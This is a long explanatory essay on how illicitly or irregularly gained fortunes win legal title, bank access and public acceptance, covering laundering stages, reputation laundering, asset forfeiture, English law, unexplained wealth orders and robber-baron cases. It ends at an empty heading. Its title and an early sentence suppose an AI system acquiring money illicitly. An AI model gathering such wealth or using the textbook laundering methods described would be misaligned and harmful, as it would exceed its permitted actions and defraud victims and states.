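# How illicit fortunes gain legitimate standing, and whether an AI's could

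## What a fortune needs before it can be held openly

Some people who grew rich by breaking the law, or by means their contemporaries thought corrupt, later held their wealth as openly as anyone else. Courts protected their property, banks took their deposits and universities took their gifts. This change, called conversion here, does not always succeed. John D. Rockefeller stayed enormously rich and became a celebrated philanthropist, although the US Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that Standard Oil, the company behind his fortune, had broken antitrust law. Roman Abramovich, a Russian businessman who made his money in oil and metals, sold Chelsea Football Club in 2022 after Britain imposed sanctions on him. *Chelsea sale funds earn £103m as government presses Abramovich* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that he still could not access the £2.5 billion from the sale four years later. Ministers are preparing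 for a possible court case to release the money for humanitarian work in Ukraine, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *Chelsea Football Club* (2026).

Britain acted against Abramovich over alleged close ties to President Vladimir Putin, not because a court had ruled on how he made his money. Abramovich denies such ties, according to GOAL's *Sir Keir Starmer warns Roman Abramovich to 'pay up now'*. An AI that gained money illicitly would face the same obstacles as a human being and one more, because only legal persons, meaning human beings and entities such as companies, can legally own anything.

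### Illicit and irregular wealth

An illicit fortune comes from breaking the law in force at the time. An irregular fortune comes from conduct that was lawful or legally unsettled, but that many people regard as unfair or corrupt. The same conduct can produce either one, depending on the year and the country.

Whether a fortune is illicit depends on whose law is applied, as foreign bribery shows. In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans American companies from bribing foreign officials. German companies could write off foreign bribes against their taxes until 1998 (Cooley, Heathershaw and Sharman, 2018, *The Rise of Kleptocracy*). If an American and a German engineering firm had each bribed the same minister in 1990 to win similar contracts, the American firm's profit would have been illicit under its own country's law, while the German firm's would have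 been irregular under German law. The minister's share would have been illicit whichever firm paid it, because he would very probably have broken the law of the country he served.

Attitudes then changed quickly. Cooley and colleagues date the shift to the 1990s, when the campaign group Transparency International began to rank countries by perceived corruption and governments signed the first of several anti-bribery treaties. These changes made the earlier German profits look much worse but did not make them criminal, because criminal law generally does not punish conduct that was lawful when it took place.

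The distinction reflects where the holder has to start, not how much harm was done. Someone with an irregular fortune usually has a deed, a contract or an auction result that a court might uphold, and mainly has to win over the public and the next government. Someone with an illicit fortune must first overcome the legal barriers to holding it. An irregular fortune can still do more harm than an illicit one. A ruler who controls the legislature can loot a country without breaking its laws by granting his family the national mining concession by statute, while a smuggler who builds an illicit fortune by dodging a tariff hurts far fewer people.

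### Title, access and acceptance

To hold a fortune openly, its holder needs title, access and acceptance. Title is the legal right to own something, and it is valuable because other people must respect it. An owner can ask a court, backed by the police, to evict a squatter or recover a debt. Someone who merely controls property, because he has the keys or the password, can lose it to anyone stronger or better informed. Access means that banks, brokers, insurers and buyers will deal with the holder. Without it, a fortune can buy very little. Acceptance means that other people treat the holder as a legitimate owner. It matters because officials have discretion, business partners can choose whom they sign with, and a rich man whom everybody considers a thief is an easy target for politicians.

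Title, access and acceptance can each exist without the others. Abramovich has title to the Chelsea money without access to it. The funds still legally belong to him, The Moscow Times (2025) reported, but nobody can move them without a licence from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation. They earned £102.8 million in interest in the year to June 2025, by Gallagher's account, and that money is frozen too. A thief who hides behind an anonymous company has access without title or acceptance. The bank serves the company, the victim still has the better claim, and nobody knows enough about the thief to accept or reject him. A smuggler may have acceptance without title or access. His home town may be fond of him even though the state has blocked his accounts and prosecutors are proving that the money was never his.

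In practice the three depend on one another. Banks check what newspapers have written about a prospective customer, so bad press can stop him from opening an account. Clear title to a building lets its owner borrow against it. Losing one can also lead to losing another. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, democracies froze and seized oligarchs' assets. The National Endowment for Democracy (2022), an American foundation that funds democracy programmes abroad, described how cultural institutions, sports franchises and universities then had to confront their part in laundering the oligarchs' reputations.

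### What money laundering does

Money laundering is the best-known way to make dirty money usable, and it provides access. The United Nations Development Programme's *Anti Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Policy* gives the textbook account, in which launderers conceal the origin of illegally obtained money in three stages, usually by passing it through a complicated sequence of transactions.

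An official who has collected $5 million in cash bribes might launder it in three stages. In the first, placement, he gets the cash into the financial system, perhaps by mixing it with the daily takings of a restaurant he secretly owns. In the second, layering, he moves the money between accounts, companies and countries until an investigator can no longer trace it from start to finish. One company might lend to a second, which pays a third for consulting work that nobody did. In the last stage, integration (which UNDP calls "reintegration"), the money returns to the ordinary economy with an innocent explanation. For example, an investment company buys a block of flats, and the official then receives rent.

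Kleptocrats, the rulers, officials and associates who grow rich by looting a state, can often skip placement because a state company's revenue is already in the banking system and they only need to divert it. Cooley and colleagues give the example of Talco, Tajikistan's state aluminium company and largest exporter. Its profits went into shell companies in the British Virgin Islands and then paid for, among other things, purchases and business dealings that benefited members of the president's family. A shell company exists on paper and does no business of its own. If its owner can't be traced, it accomplishes most of the layering.

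Such companies are not hard to get. Sharman, with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielsen, tested this by sending more than 7,400 requests from fictitious clients, who posed varying risks of corruption, to firms around the world that set up companies. International standards require these firms to identify a company's real owner. British and American providers complied less often than those in supposedly shady tax havens. The test measures how providers respond to dubious customers, which is better evidence than the rules they are meant to follow.

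Luxury property is a favourite place for integration. When the US Treasury began to require disclosure of the real buyer in certain all-cash purchases, above $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami, it found that financial institutions had already filed suspicious-activity reports on 30 percent of the owners or representatives it identified. This suggests that people whom banks had flagged could still buy expensive flats. It doesn't show how much of the property was bought with criminal money, because a suspicious-activity report records a suspicion, not a finding of guilt.

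Even when all three stages go well, the owner's position is weaker than it looks, because laundering hides a defect in title without repairing it. If someone reconstructs the trail ten years later, the flats may still be proceeds of crime. The laundering is usually a further crime, since the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, calls on every country to criminalise it. Others can also ask how the owner became rich. An official on a modest salary who owns a block of flats may have a cover story for the purchase but no explanation for how he came to have so much money. A British law of 2017 gave investigators greater powers to examine such unexplained wealth.

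A fortune also needs political safety, which skill in layering does not guarantee. In Kyrgyzstan, according to Cooley and colleagues, businessmen linked to the son of President Kurmanbek Bakiyev ran Asia Universal Bank as a node in the offshore system, and billions of dollars flowed through it into the accounts of anonymous companies. The bank had three former US senators on its board and relations with major international banks. Bakiyev nonetheless lost power in 2010, and his son fled to Britain.

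### Reputation laundering

Putting senators on that board is a different activity, reputation laundering, which is the use of gifts, honours and associations to hide or offset a discreditable past. The phrase goes back at least to 1996, when it appeared in *The United Nations and Transnational Organized Crime*, edited by Phil Williams and Ernesto Savona, where it meant acquiring respectability in a new environment. A gangster who moves to another city and joins prestigious clubs would fit that meaning. By 2010 the *Guardian* was applying the phrase to London public relations firms that worked for foreign heads of state, and in 2016 Transparency International's British branch defined it as concealing past or present corrupt acts while presenting the culprit in a positive light. Cooley and colleagues narrow it to kleptocrats, whose helpers obscure the evidence of corruption at home and rebrand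 them as "engaged global citizens".

These definitions conflate hiding a past with offsetting it, and the two aims call for different behaviour. To hide a past, someone needs other people not to know about it, whereas to offset it he needs them to know and to think that the good outweighs it, or at least to stop minding. A kleptocrat who hires lawyers to discourage journalists is trying to hide his past. Secrecy wouldn't help a magnate whose name is already notorious, but he can try to offset his past by building a hospital.

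Reputation laundering also conflicts with money laundering, which depends on avoiding attention. Someone laundering his reputation seeks publicity, for example by having a museum wing named after him. Cooley and colleagues treat this visibility as a hallmark of modern kleptocracy, and contrast it with how drug traffickers and terrorists hide their foreign connections. The publicity is risky, since each gala or honorary title gives reporters a reason to ask where the money came from. Some holders evidently accept the risk because a prominent foreign friend may be useful if they run into trouble at home.

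One difficulty with the term "reputation laundering" is that it assumes a motive. A gift to a university looks the same whether the donor is buying silence, believes in education or likes to see his name on a building, and many donors probably have all of these reasons. Anyone can check whether a large donation came from a controversial fortune, but calling it reputation laundering is an accusation that donors usually reject.

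### Freezing, seizure and forfeiture

States have several ways to interrupt a conversion, which news reports often confuse. An asset freeze bans the use or transfer of property but leaves its ownership unchanged, so the owner of a frozen yacht may not sell or charter it. Seizure goes further because the state takes possession of the property, usually while a court decides what should happen to it. Forfeiture, which many countries call confiscation, permanently transfers the property to the state by legal order. The state may then sell the yacht, and the former owner no longer has any right to it.

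Of the three requirements, freezing and seizure restrict access, while only forfeiture ends title. The British government therefore cannot simply send the Chelsea money to Ukraine, however long it has been frozen. After forfeiture, a state can decide how to use the proceeds. FATF (2025) describes a confiscated London apartment whose income now funds an orphanage in Mongolia with more than 300 children. It also describes a Swiss case in which the authorities ordered the confiscation of over 313 million Swiss francs and set up a fund for the population that large-scale corruption had harmed.

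Forfeiting property requires stronger proof than freezing it. A government can usually impose a sanctions freeze by executive decision, on grounds such as a person's association with a foreign regime. Forfeiture normally requires a court to connect the particular property with a crime, although many countries allow this without first convicting the owner. Some fortunes therefore stay frozen because the government considers them too suspect to release but lacks the documentation a court would need to forfeit them.

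### Why nobody can compute a success rate

The known cases cannot be used to estimate how often conversion works, because they are badly skewed towards failures. Thieves who fail appear in court reports and on front pages, but one who converts a fortune so completely that nobody ever connects it with the theft appears in every record as an ordinary investor.

Suppose *S* illicit fortunes convert and *F* fail, and the public learns of a share *a* of the conversions and a share *b* of the failures. The success rate among known cases is then *aS*/(*aS* + *bF*), which matches the true rate, *S*/(*S* + *F*), only if *a* and *b* are equal. To use invented numbers, if 600 fortunes convert and 400 fail, and the public learns of 1 percent of the conversions and half of the failures, the record will contain 6 successes and 200 failures. If only 12 convert and 400 fail, and the public learns of half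 of each group, the record will contain the same numbers. The true success rate is 60 percent in the first case and about 3 percent in the second, but no one could tell from the record which case was real.

Official statistics do not fill the gap. FATF cites Interpol and United Nations figures which suggest that states confiscate a very low percentage of criminal assets, and it rates more than 80 percent of jurisdictions as low or moderate in effectiveness at recovering them. But money that escapes confiscation has not necessarily been converted. The thief may have spent it, lost it to a partner, or left it in an account he dares not touch. Estimates of the total amount laundered are no more reliable. Nazzari and Riccardi (2024), in *Cleaning mafia cash*, note that scholars have heavily criticised these estimates for lacking valid data and reliable methods, and that most are still cited.

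Which fortunes count as converted also depends on when the count is made. A list drawn up in 2021 might well have included that of Abramovich, who then owned one of the most famous football clubs in the world, but it would have needed correcting a year later.

The known successes are also biased towards fortunes whose origins were public and whose owners won acceptance anyway. Rockefeller's methods were notorious in his lifetime, so historians can study how his fortune outlived the scandal. Owners who relied on concealment, and were good at it, left historians nothing to study. The known cases therefore show how lawsuits, politics and gifts can win acceptance and where they fail, but are poor evidence of how common these approaches are compared with secrecy.

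## How the law cures a defective title, and when it refuses

Laundering only hides a defect in title, but some legal rules remove it. The defect can be removed by the passage of time, a sale to an innocent buyer, a settlement with the state or an amnesty. These rules give title only to a legal person, and most of them help the people who deal with a thief more than the thief. English law is a useful guide to them because so much suspect money has ended up in London.

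### Time and possession

A limitation period is a deadline for bringing a legal claim. If a friend borrows a violin, comes to believe that it was a gift and refuses to return it, English law gives the lender six years to sue. After that, the lender loses both the right to sue and ownership of the violin, and the friend becomes its owner.

Under the Limitation Act 1980, a victim of theft can sue the thief at any time, and "theft" includes fraud, blackmail and thefts committed abroad. The six-year time limit starts only when someone buys the stolen goods in good faith. After six years, the buyer owns the goods, although the victim can still sue the thief. The court presumes that every later dealing is connected with the theft unless whoever holds the goods proves that someone bought them in good faith.

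For other kinds of claim, if the defendant committed fraud or deliberately hid the relevant facts, the limitation period under the same Act starts only when the claimant discovers this or could reasonably have done so. Skilful laundering may therefore delay the deadline for decades.

For land, the comparable rule is adverse possession, which lets someone who openly occupies land without permission become its owner. In England a squatter on registered land can apply for title after ten years, but the owner gets a warning and normally has two more years to evict him. The occupation can count even if it is a crime. In *Best v Chief Land Registrar* (2015), the Court of Appeal allowed a man to rely on his years in an empty house although Parliament had made squatting in homes a crime in 2012. But few modern fortunes consist of land that the holder has just occupied, and time limits protect a holder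 only if courts enforce them. Russian courts have let prosecutors reclaim companies privatised in the 1990s despite such limits.

### Buying in good faith

A good-faith purchaser pays fair value without knowing of a defect in the seller's title. Under English law, he usually doesn't become the owner of stolen goods, on the principle that nobody can give what he does not have. If he buys a stolen painting, the original owner can take it back until the six-year limitation period ends. Italian law instead makes an honest buyer the owner as soon as he receives the painting.

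Selling stolen goods abroad can therefore cure a defective title. In *Winkworth v Christie's* (1980), thieves had taken Japanese works of art from a house in England and sold them in Italy to a collector, who later sent them to London for auction. The English judge held that Italian law governed the sale, even though the original owner had never agreed to the works leaving England. An innocent person bears the loss under either country's rule, but the English rule encourages buyers to check where things came from, and the Italian rule encourages owners to guard them.

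The law cures a defective title to money or shares more easily than one to a painting. A shopkeeper who unsuspectingly takes stolen banknotes in payment can keep them, because trade would be very slow if shopkeepers had to investigate every customer. A thief who buys shares with stolen money normally becomes their legal owner, and the victim has an equitable interest in them. Courts will enforce that interest against the thief, but not against someone who later buys the shares for value without knowing of the interest. That buyer gets good title immediately, without waiting six years.

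### Settlement with the state

A government agency can agree to take part of a suspect fortune and drop its claim to the rest. In Britain that agency is usually the National Crime Agency (NCA). It accused Mansoor Mahmood Hussain, a Leeds businessman, of laundering money for well-known criminals. He gave up 45 properties worth £9.8 million and is understood to have kept four mortgaged ones, according to *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025), a report by the British anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption.

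Zamira Hajiyeva got better terms from the NCA, which suspected that she had bought a Knightsbridge house and a Berkshire golf club with money that her husband, a jailed banker, had embezzled in Azerbaijan. After six years of litigation, she agreed in 2024 to forfeit both in return for 30 percent of the sale proceeds. The court order contains no admission of liability and no finding against her.

Such a deal binds only the parties to it. Binghai Su, a suspect in a huge Singaporean laundering case, and his wife had surrendered $243 million in Singapore, according to Spotlight on Corruption, but the NCA still pursued his property in London. In 2025 he agreed to forfeit nine flats, a collection of Chinese art and three dinosaur skeletons, and to receive 25 percent of the sale proceeds.

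### Amnesty in Kazakhstan

An amnesty offers the same terms to everyone who qualifies. Kazakhstan held one from September 2014 to the end of 2016, its third according to the accounting firm KPMG (2016). It let citizens and residents declare money, securities, company stakes and real estate they had received before the programme began (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2014). A businessman who had registered his flats in his driver's name could transfer them to himself, and the state would recognise him as the owner.

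Declaring money was free if the owner deposited it in a special account at a Kazakh bank or the post office. Otherwise he paid a fee of 10 percent, which also applied to property abroad. In return, the state cancelled the income tax he owed on the underlying earnings and gave him immunity from prosecution for a list of economic offences. Officials could not open an investigation because of a declaration or use the declaration as evidence of those offences.

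The law excluded property gained through theft, corruption and many other crimes, and the authorities could cancel the result if someone broke the rules. But a person who deposited cash only had to file a declaration and a certificate of the deposit, so in practice the exclusion depended on someone else proving where the cash came from.

Kazakhs had declared only 84 billion tenge under the programme by November 2015, as bne IntelliNews' *Government remains in the dark about Kazakh shadow economy* reported, and the government then simplified the procedure. The final total was 5.7 trillion tenge, or about $17 billion, from more than 140,000 people. More than half of it came at the very end, according to the finance minister's figures in The Times of Central Asia's *Around $17 billion legalized in Kazakhstan's capital amnesty campaign*. bne IntelliNews compared this total, about 10 percent of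 GDP, with a shadow economy of 30 to 40 percent. The comparison is loose because people had built up the declared assets over many years, while a shadow economy is measured per year. The declarations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $17 billion was stolen and how much was merely untaxed.

### A theft of $10 million, thirty years on

Suppose a director of an English company steals $10 million from it and uses the money to buy a small software business from its founder, who suspects nothing. After a year the business is worth $12 million. By the tenth year it is worth $100 million, and the director sells 40 percent of the shares for $40 million to a pension fund that also suspects nothing. He leaves the $40 million in a bank. For simplicity, nothing changes in value after that.

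| Claim | After one year | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Robbed company against the director | $10 million plus interest, or shares worth $12 million | Shares worth $60 million and the $40 million in the bank |
| Robbed company against the founder | Nothing | Nothing |
| Robbed company against the pension fund | No purchase yet | Nothing |
| State, by civil action against the property | Shares worth $12 million, unless the robbed company claims them | Nothing |
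| State, by prosecuting the director | Punishment and confiscation | Punishment and confiscation |

The company can claim the shares by tracing, which means following value from one asset into the next. It traces the $10 million from its own account into the shares, then traces 40 percent of the shares into the sale money. Tracing gives it the growth as well as the original sum. If the business had failed, the company would instead sue the director for $10 million.

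If the director had bought a $20 million business with $10 million of his own money and the stolen $10 million, the company would get half of it. The House of Lords applied this principle in *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), where a trustee had paid some of his life-insurance premiums with other people's money. The victims received a proportionate share of the £1 million payout, which was far more than a refund of the premiums. A court can make an allowance for the skill and effort the director put into growing the software business, but judges are reluctant to give one to a thief.

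He can't rely on the passage of time either. English law treats directors as trustees of their company's money and sets no time limit on claims against a dishonest trustee. A daughter who inherited the shares would lack the pension fund's protection, because she paid nothing for them, but a time limit might eventually bar a claim against her.

The state has less time to sue than the victim. The Limitation Act bars civil recovery of criminal property after 20 years, and for shares bought with stolen money the period runs from the theft rather than the purchase. There is no time limit on prosecuting theft, so prosecutors could still charge the director and, if he were convicted, ask for a confiscation order.

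A much larger dispute over who gets the growth is now before the London courts. Britain holds 61,245 seized bitcoin, and Chinese fraud victims want a share. *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026) puts the bitcoin's value at $5.1 billion. A judge ruled in October 2026 that Chinese law decides what the victims own. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that the ruling improves Britain's chances of keeping the bitcoin.

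### Actions against property, and fresh offences

Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against a thing, which is why American cases have names like *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006). In the English version, civil recovery, an agency must show that property more likely than not came from unlawful conduct. It needs no conviction, and the owner's state of mind is irrelevant (Clancy, *Proving the dough*, 2021). A court in Guernsey forfeited more than $15 million linked to an American lawyer who had built a network of false identities, even though the lawyer had died (Guernsey Press, *Island seizes $15m from late lawyer in landmark ruling*, 2026).

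Bank accounts have been the most productive target. Spotlight on Corruption found that British agencies froze £1.1 billion in accounts between 2018 and March 2025 and permanently recovered 29 percent of it. Reliance on foreign evidence often weakens these cases. The Serious Fraud Office won a $7.7 million forfeiture order against Mario de Miranda, a former executive of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, relying partly on his conviction in Brazil. A Brazilian court later overturned the conviction, and he challenged the order in September 2025.

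Laundering law creates another obstacle, because each new transaction can be a new crime. In the United States, prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal offence. Someone who stole money thirty years ago may be safe from a charge of theft, but if he knowingly moves more than $10,000 of the proceeds through a bank tomorrow, he commits a laundering offence and a new five-year period begins. His banker and lawyer also risk prosecution if they know where the money came from. He may therefore be able to keep the money only if he doesn't use it. An honest buyer does not have this problem, since under English law, as Clancy notes, a launderer must at least suspect that the property came from crime.

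### Unexplained wealth orders

Investigators often suspect that a flat was bought with corrupt money but can't prove it, because the evidence is in a country whose government won't help. Since 2018, British agencies have been able to seek an unexplained wealth order (UWO) in such cases, which requires the holder to explain how they obtained the property.

To obtain an unexplained wealth order, an agency must show the High Court reasonable cause to believe that a person holds property worth more than £50,000. It must also show reasonable grounds to suspect that his known lawful income could not have paid for the property or, since a reform in 2022, that he obtained it through unlawful conduct. He must also be suspected of links to serious crime or be a "politically exposed person", meaning a foreign holder of high office or a relative or close associate of one. If he ignores the order without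 a reasonable excuse, a court will presume in later proceedings that the property came from crime unless he shows otherwise. If he answers fully, the presumption does not apply and the agency must prove its case in the ordinary way, so the order works best against people who have no plausible explanation.

In the Baker case, the NCA obtained unexplained wealth orders in 2019 over three London properties reportedly worth £80 million (Kingsley Napley, *Unexplained Wealth Orders discharged*, 2020). It argued that the properties had been used to launder the criminal proceeds of Rakhat Aliyev, a former Kazakh official who had died in an Austrian prison. Offshore companies and foundations held the properties, and the case is named after Andrew Baker, the president of two of the foundations. The real owners were Aliyev's former wife, Dariga Nazarbayeva, and their son, Nurali Aliyev. They came forward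 voluntarily and produced loan confirmations and share records to show that they had paid with their own wealth.

The NCA continued to defend its three unexplained wealth orders (UWOs), but the judge, Lang (2020), discharged them all in *NCA v Baker + Ors*. She called the agency's reasoning "artificial and flawed" and said that it had neglected obvious lines of enquiry. She also warned against treating complicated offshore ownership as suspicious in itself, since people also use it for privacy and lawful tax planning. The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal. Clancy was troubled by the judge's references to an "irresistible inference" of crime, a standard from criminal trials. An agency that could already meet that standard would have little need for a UWO.

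The defeat also led to a legal bill of £1.5 million, *The Times* reported, and in 2022 Parliament limited the costs agencies would have to pay if they lost. Use of the orders has since recovered a little. Agencies sought and obtained five in the year to May 2025, according to the *Unexplained wealth orders annual report 2024 to 2025*, against the roughly 20 a year the government had originally expected. The minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Unexplained Wealth Orders* that only two of those five had led to recoveries by April 2026.

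By late 2025, UWOs had helped recover about £43.1 million, which Spotlight on Corruption estimated was 2.3 percent of the criminal assets recovered over seven years. The cases then got bigger. *Lyxyacht och åtta bilar frysta* (Colliander, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 the High Court froze about £50 million in assets, including a yacht and eight cars, belonging to two Britons whom no court has convicted. In November, Haijin Su, who had been convicted in the Singapore case, agreed to surrender 75 percent of his British assets, about £35 million, according to the National Crime Agency's *Two more suspected international money launderers lose £55m to the NCA*.

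These results show that a UWO can lead a suspect to negotiate. Taylor (2026), in *Quick wins, lost scrutiny*, objects that early settlements spare suspects and their professional helpers a public hearing. Parliament designed the orders mainly for use against politicians and officials, but the three cases that Spotlight on Corruption knew to be under way in 2025 all involved suspected organised criminals instead.

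### Whether an old wrong can expire

Philosophers disagree about whether time should cure a defective title. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it should. He saw property as a convention that people adopt mainly to keep possession stable, because goods are scarce and easy to take. After many years nobody may be able to establish who held a thing first, and people are especially unwilling to give up what they have long used. On Hume's account, time changes nothing in the object, and the property it creates is "the offspring of the sentiments". He thought governments gain authority in much the same way, since almost all began with usurpation or rebellion.

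Hume's argument supports an honest holder's title better than a thief's. If bank records show who took the $10 million, there is no uncertainty for a time limit to resolve. And letting thieves keep what they hold for long enough gives them a reason to steal and wait, which makes everyone else's possessions less stable.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person is entitled to a thing only if he justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. When a holding traces back to a theft, his principle of rectification calls for an estimate of what would have happened without the theft. Nozick admitted that he did not know how to work out this principle in detail.

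The software business shows why that is hard. At 3 percent interest, the robbed company's $10 million would have grown to about $24 million in thirty years. But without the theft, the founder might have kept the business and made $100 million himself, or managed it so badly that it failed. Jeremy Waldron argued in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) that there may be no fact about what people would freely have chosen. Tracing avoids this problem by following actual transactions, though it gives the robbed company far more than it would probably have earned.

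Waldron also argued that changed circumstances can supersede an injustice. In his example, several groups on a savanna each own a waterhole, and one group unjustly forces its way into another's while water is plentiful. If every other waterhole then dries up, the intruders become entitled to share the one that remains. Waldron was thinking mainly of land taken from indigenous peoples, on which many others now depend.

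The waterhole argument rests on need, so it gives a rich thief little support. It better supports the pensioners whose fund bought 40 percent of the software business. A. John Simmons replied in "Historical Rights and Fair Shares" (1995) that new circumstances may reduce or alter what victims can claim without extinguishing the claim. English law alters the robbed company's claim in a similar way. The company loses its claim to the pension fund's shares but gains one to the $40 million the fund paid for them.

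## How American industrial fortunes outlasted their origins

The American railroad, oil and steel magnates of the late nineteenth century mostly had good title to their wealth. Courts recognised them as the owners of their company shares, so they had little need for amnesties or time limits on legal claims. Their critics, who called them robber barons, attacked the way the companies had made the money. Some of the methods were crimes at the time. Congress banned others only after the magnates had grown rich from them, and the bans did not take that wealth away.

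### The fight for the Erie Railroad

Daniel Drew, a former cattle drover, was treasurer of the Erie Railroad and speculated in its shares. Charles Francis Adams Jr. described in *A Chapter of Erie* (1869) how Drew combined the two roles in 1866. Drew lent the company $3.5 million and took as security 28,000 unissued shares and $3 million of bonds that he could exchange for shares. He then sold Erie shares short, promising to deliver them later at the current price of about $95. When delivery fell due, he released 58,000 new shares at once and the price dropped to $50. He made $45 on each share he had sold at $95 and could now supply at $50.

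In 1868 Cornelius Vanderbilt, who controlled the rival New York Central, tried to buy a majority of the Erie's shares. Drew and two fellow directors, Jay Gould and James Fisk, kept creating more. The law did not let the company sell new shares below their face value of $100, but it could borrow to finish and operate the line by issuing bonds that could be converted into shares. Drew's broker bought $5 million of these bonds at a discount and had 50,000 shares within ten minutes of the committee meeting that approved the sale. This batch and a second in March raised the number of shares needed for a majority from about 125,500 to 175,500. Selling shares for less than their face value is called stock watering, because each existing share then has a smaller claim on the same railroad.

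Adams considered the bonds an indirect way of doing something clearly illegal, though he noted that New York's courts had not settled the point. That made the first batch irregular, and the second was worse because George Barnard, a judge friendly to Vanderbilt, had by then forbidden any new shares. Fisk got around the order by seizing the books of share certificates from a messenger and running off. The directors had also persuaded a Brooklyn judge to order them to keep converting bonds, so anything they did would have put them in contempt of one court or the other. Vanderbilt unknowingly bought the new shares, and the directors fled to New Jersey with about $7 million of his money.

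They then got the law changed. The lower house of New York's legislature rejected a bill to legalise the new shares by 83 votes to 32. Gould went to Albany, the state capital, after the company's president had drawn $500,000 from its treasury. According to Adams, Gould admitted giving one man $5,000 "just to smooth him over", and another man reportedly took $100,000 from one side and then $70,000 from the other to disappear. Investigators never proved that any legislator took a bribe. Three weeks after the bill's defeat, Vanderbilt withdrew his opposition and the house passed an amended version by 101 to 6. Barnard fined most of the directors $10 each for contempt and did not punish the leaders.

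A retroactive statute fixes a legal defect much faster than a limitation period does, and it does so for everyone who holds the shares. The Erie's ordinary shareholders bore the cost of the settlement with Vanderbilt. Their company bought back 50,000 of his shares for $2.5 million in cash and $1.25 million in another railroad's bonds, and paid him another $1 million for an option to buy 50,000 more.

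### Crédit Mobilier

The promoters of the Union Pacific, the eastern part of the first transcontinental railroad, took their profits from a line that the federal government was helping to finance. Congress had given the company land, lent it about $27 million in government bonds, and let it borrow a similar amount on a mortgage that ranked ahead of the government's own claim. Because the promoters could not pocket the borrowed money directly, they acquired a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad hire it at inflated prices.

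The largest contract covered 667 miles for $47 million, or about $70,000 a mile, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873). The government later alleged that 138 of those miles had already been built for about $27,500 each. HistoryNet reports that a congressional committee put the profit on the most lucrative contract at almost $30 million.

Oakes Ames, a promoter and congressman, worried that Congress might investigate. In the winter of 1867–68 he sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members at face value, when insiders thought them worth at least double. Some paid nothing. According to the committee that later investigated, James Garfield agreed to take ten shares for $1,047, including interest. Ames collected $1,376 in dividends on them, deducted the price and gave Garfield a cheque for the remaining $329. Garfield, who became president in 1881,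 denied ever having owned the shares, and the committee found no corrupt motive on his part.

The committee concluded that the evidence would have justified convicting Ames and another congressman, James Brooks, under an 1853 bribery law. It recommended expelling both, but the House only censured them. Both died within months. Ames always denied bribing anyone.

Congress also ordered the attorney general to sue for the money, and the suit named about 150 individuals as defendants. In 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the allegations for the sake of argument and remarked that, if they were true, directors had never committed "frauds more unmitigated" against a helpless corporation. It still dismissed the case because nobody entitled to the money was asking for it. The railroad and any innocent shareholders could have claimed it, but the railroad's directors opposed the suit and the shareholders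 were not parties to it. The government was only a lender, and its loan was not yet due.

The Union Pacific had a strong claim against its directors, but most of its shares belonged to people who had taken part in the scheme. The judges pointed out that if the railroad won, its directors could return the money to the men who had paid it.

The government fared no better against the founders of the Central Pacific, the western part of the line. It sued the estate of one of them, Leland Stanford, while his widow was using the fortune to support Stanford University. In 1896 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company's shareholders were not liable for the bonds the government had lent the company, even if they had taken large profits out of it.

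### Secret rebates

John D. Rockefeller's early advantage in oil refining depended partly on cheap transport. Railroads commonly gave large customers secret refunds, called rebates, some of which were ordinary bulk discounts. In 1870 his firm promised one railroad 60 carloads of oil a day in return for a lower rate. The railroad's manager later testified that such steady traffic cut the round trip to New York from thirty days to ten.

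The South Improvement Company, an alliance of refiners that included Rockefeller, signed secret contracts with three railroads in January 1872. Gould, by then president of the Erie, signed for one of them. According to Ida Tarbell, the journalist whose *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904) made the scheme notorious, the published rate for shipping a barrel of crude oil from the Pennsylvania oil fields to New York was to be $2.56. A member would get back $1.06 per barrel on its own oil, and the alliance would also get $1.06 on every barrel an outsider shipped. If a member and an outsider each sent one barrel, the outsider would pay $2.56 and the member's side would pay a net 44 cents. The payment on outsiders' oil, called the drawback, can't be defended as a bulk discount.

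News of the contracts leaked in February, and the oil producers refused to sell to the alliance. The railroads cancelled the contracts, and Pennsylvania revoked the alliance's charter before it had collected anything. But within those few weeks Rockefeller's Standard Oil had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. Some of the sellers said they had given in because the contracts would have ruined them. Rockefeller insisted he had paid fair prices, often to owners who were losing money and glad to sell.

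It is unclear whether rebates were illegal in 1872. Judges had long held that carriers must charge reasonable rates, but they disagreed about whether every customer had to pay the same rate. Drawbacks, in which a railroad gave one shipper part of what a competitor paid, were harder to justify. In 1885 the court-appointed manager of a small Ohio railroad was charging a refiner named George Rice 35 cents a barrel and passing 25 cents of it to Standard Oil. By the time a federal judge removed the manager, Standard had returned the money, about $340.

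| Practice | Law at the time | Later federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing legislators | Already a crime | Existing ban continued |
| Watering railroad shares | State limits, weakly enforced | Federal approval of railroad share issues, 1920 |
| Directors selling their own company short | No specific ban | Securities Exchange Act, 1934 |
| Railroad directors hiring their own firm | The railroad could ask a court to cancel the contract | Competitive bidding for large contracts, Clayton Act, 1914 |
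| Secret rebates | Conflicting court rulings | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887; penalties for those who accept rebates, Elkins Act, 1903 |
| Monopoly | Courts refused to enforce many cartel agreements | Sherman Act, 1890 |

The bribery was therefore illicit when it happened, while much of the other conduct was only irregular. Later laws could not easily apply to earlier conduct. A Cleveland refiner who sold out under pressure in 1872 had no claim under a statute Congress passed in 1890.

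### The dissolution of Standard Oil

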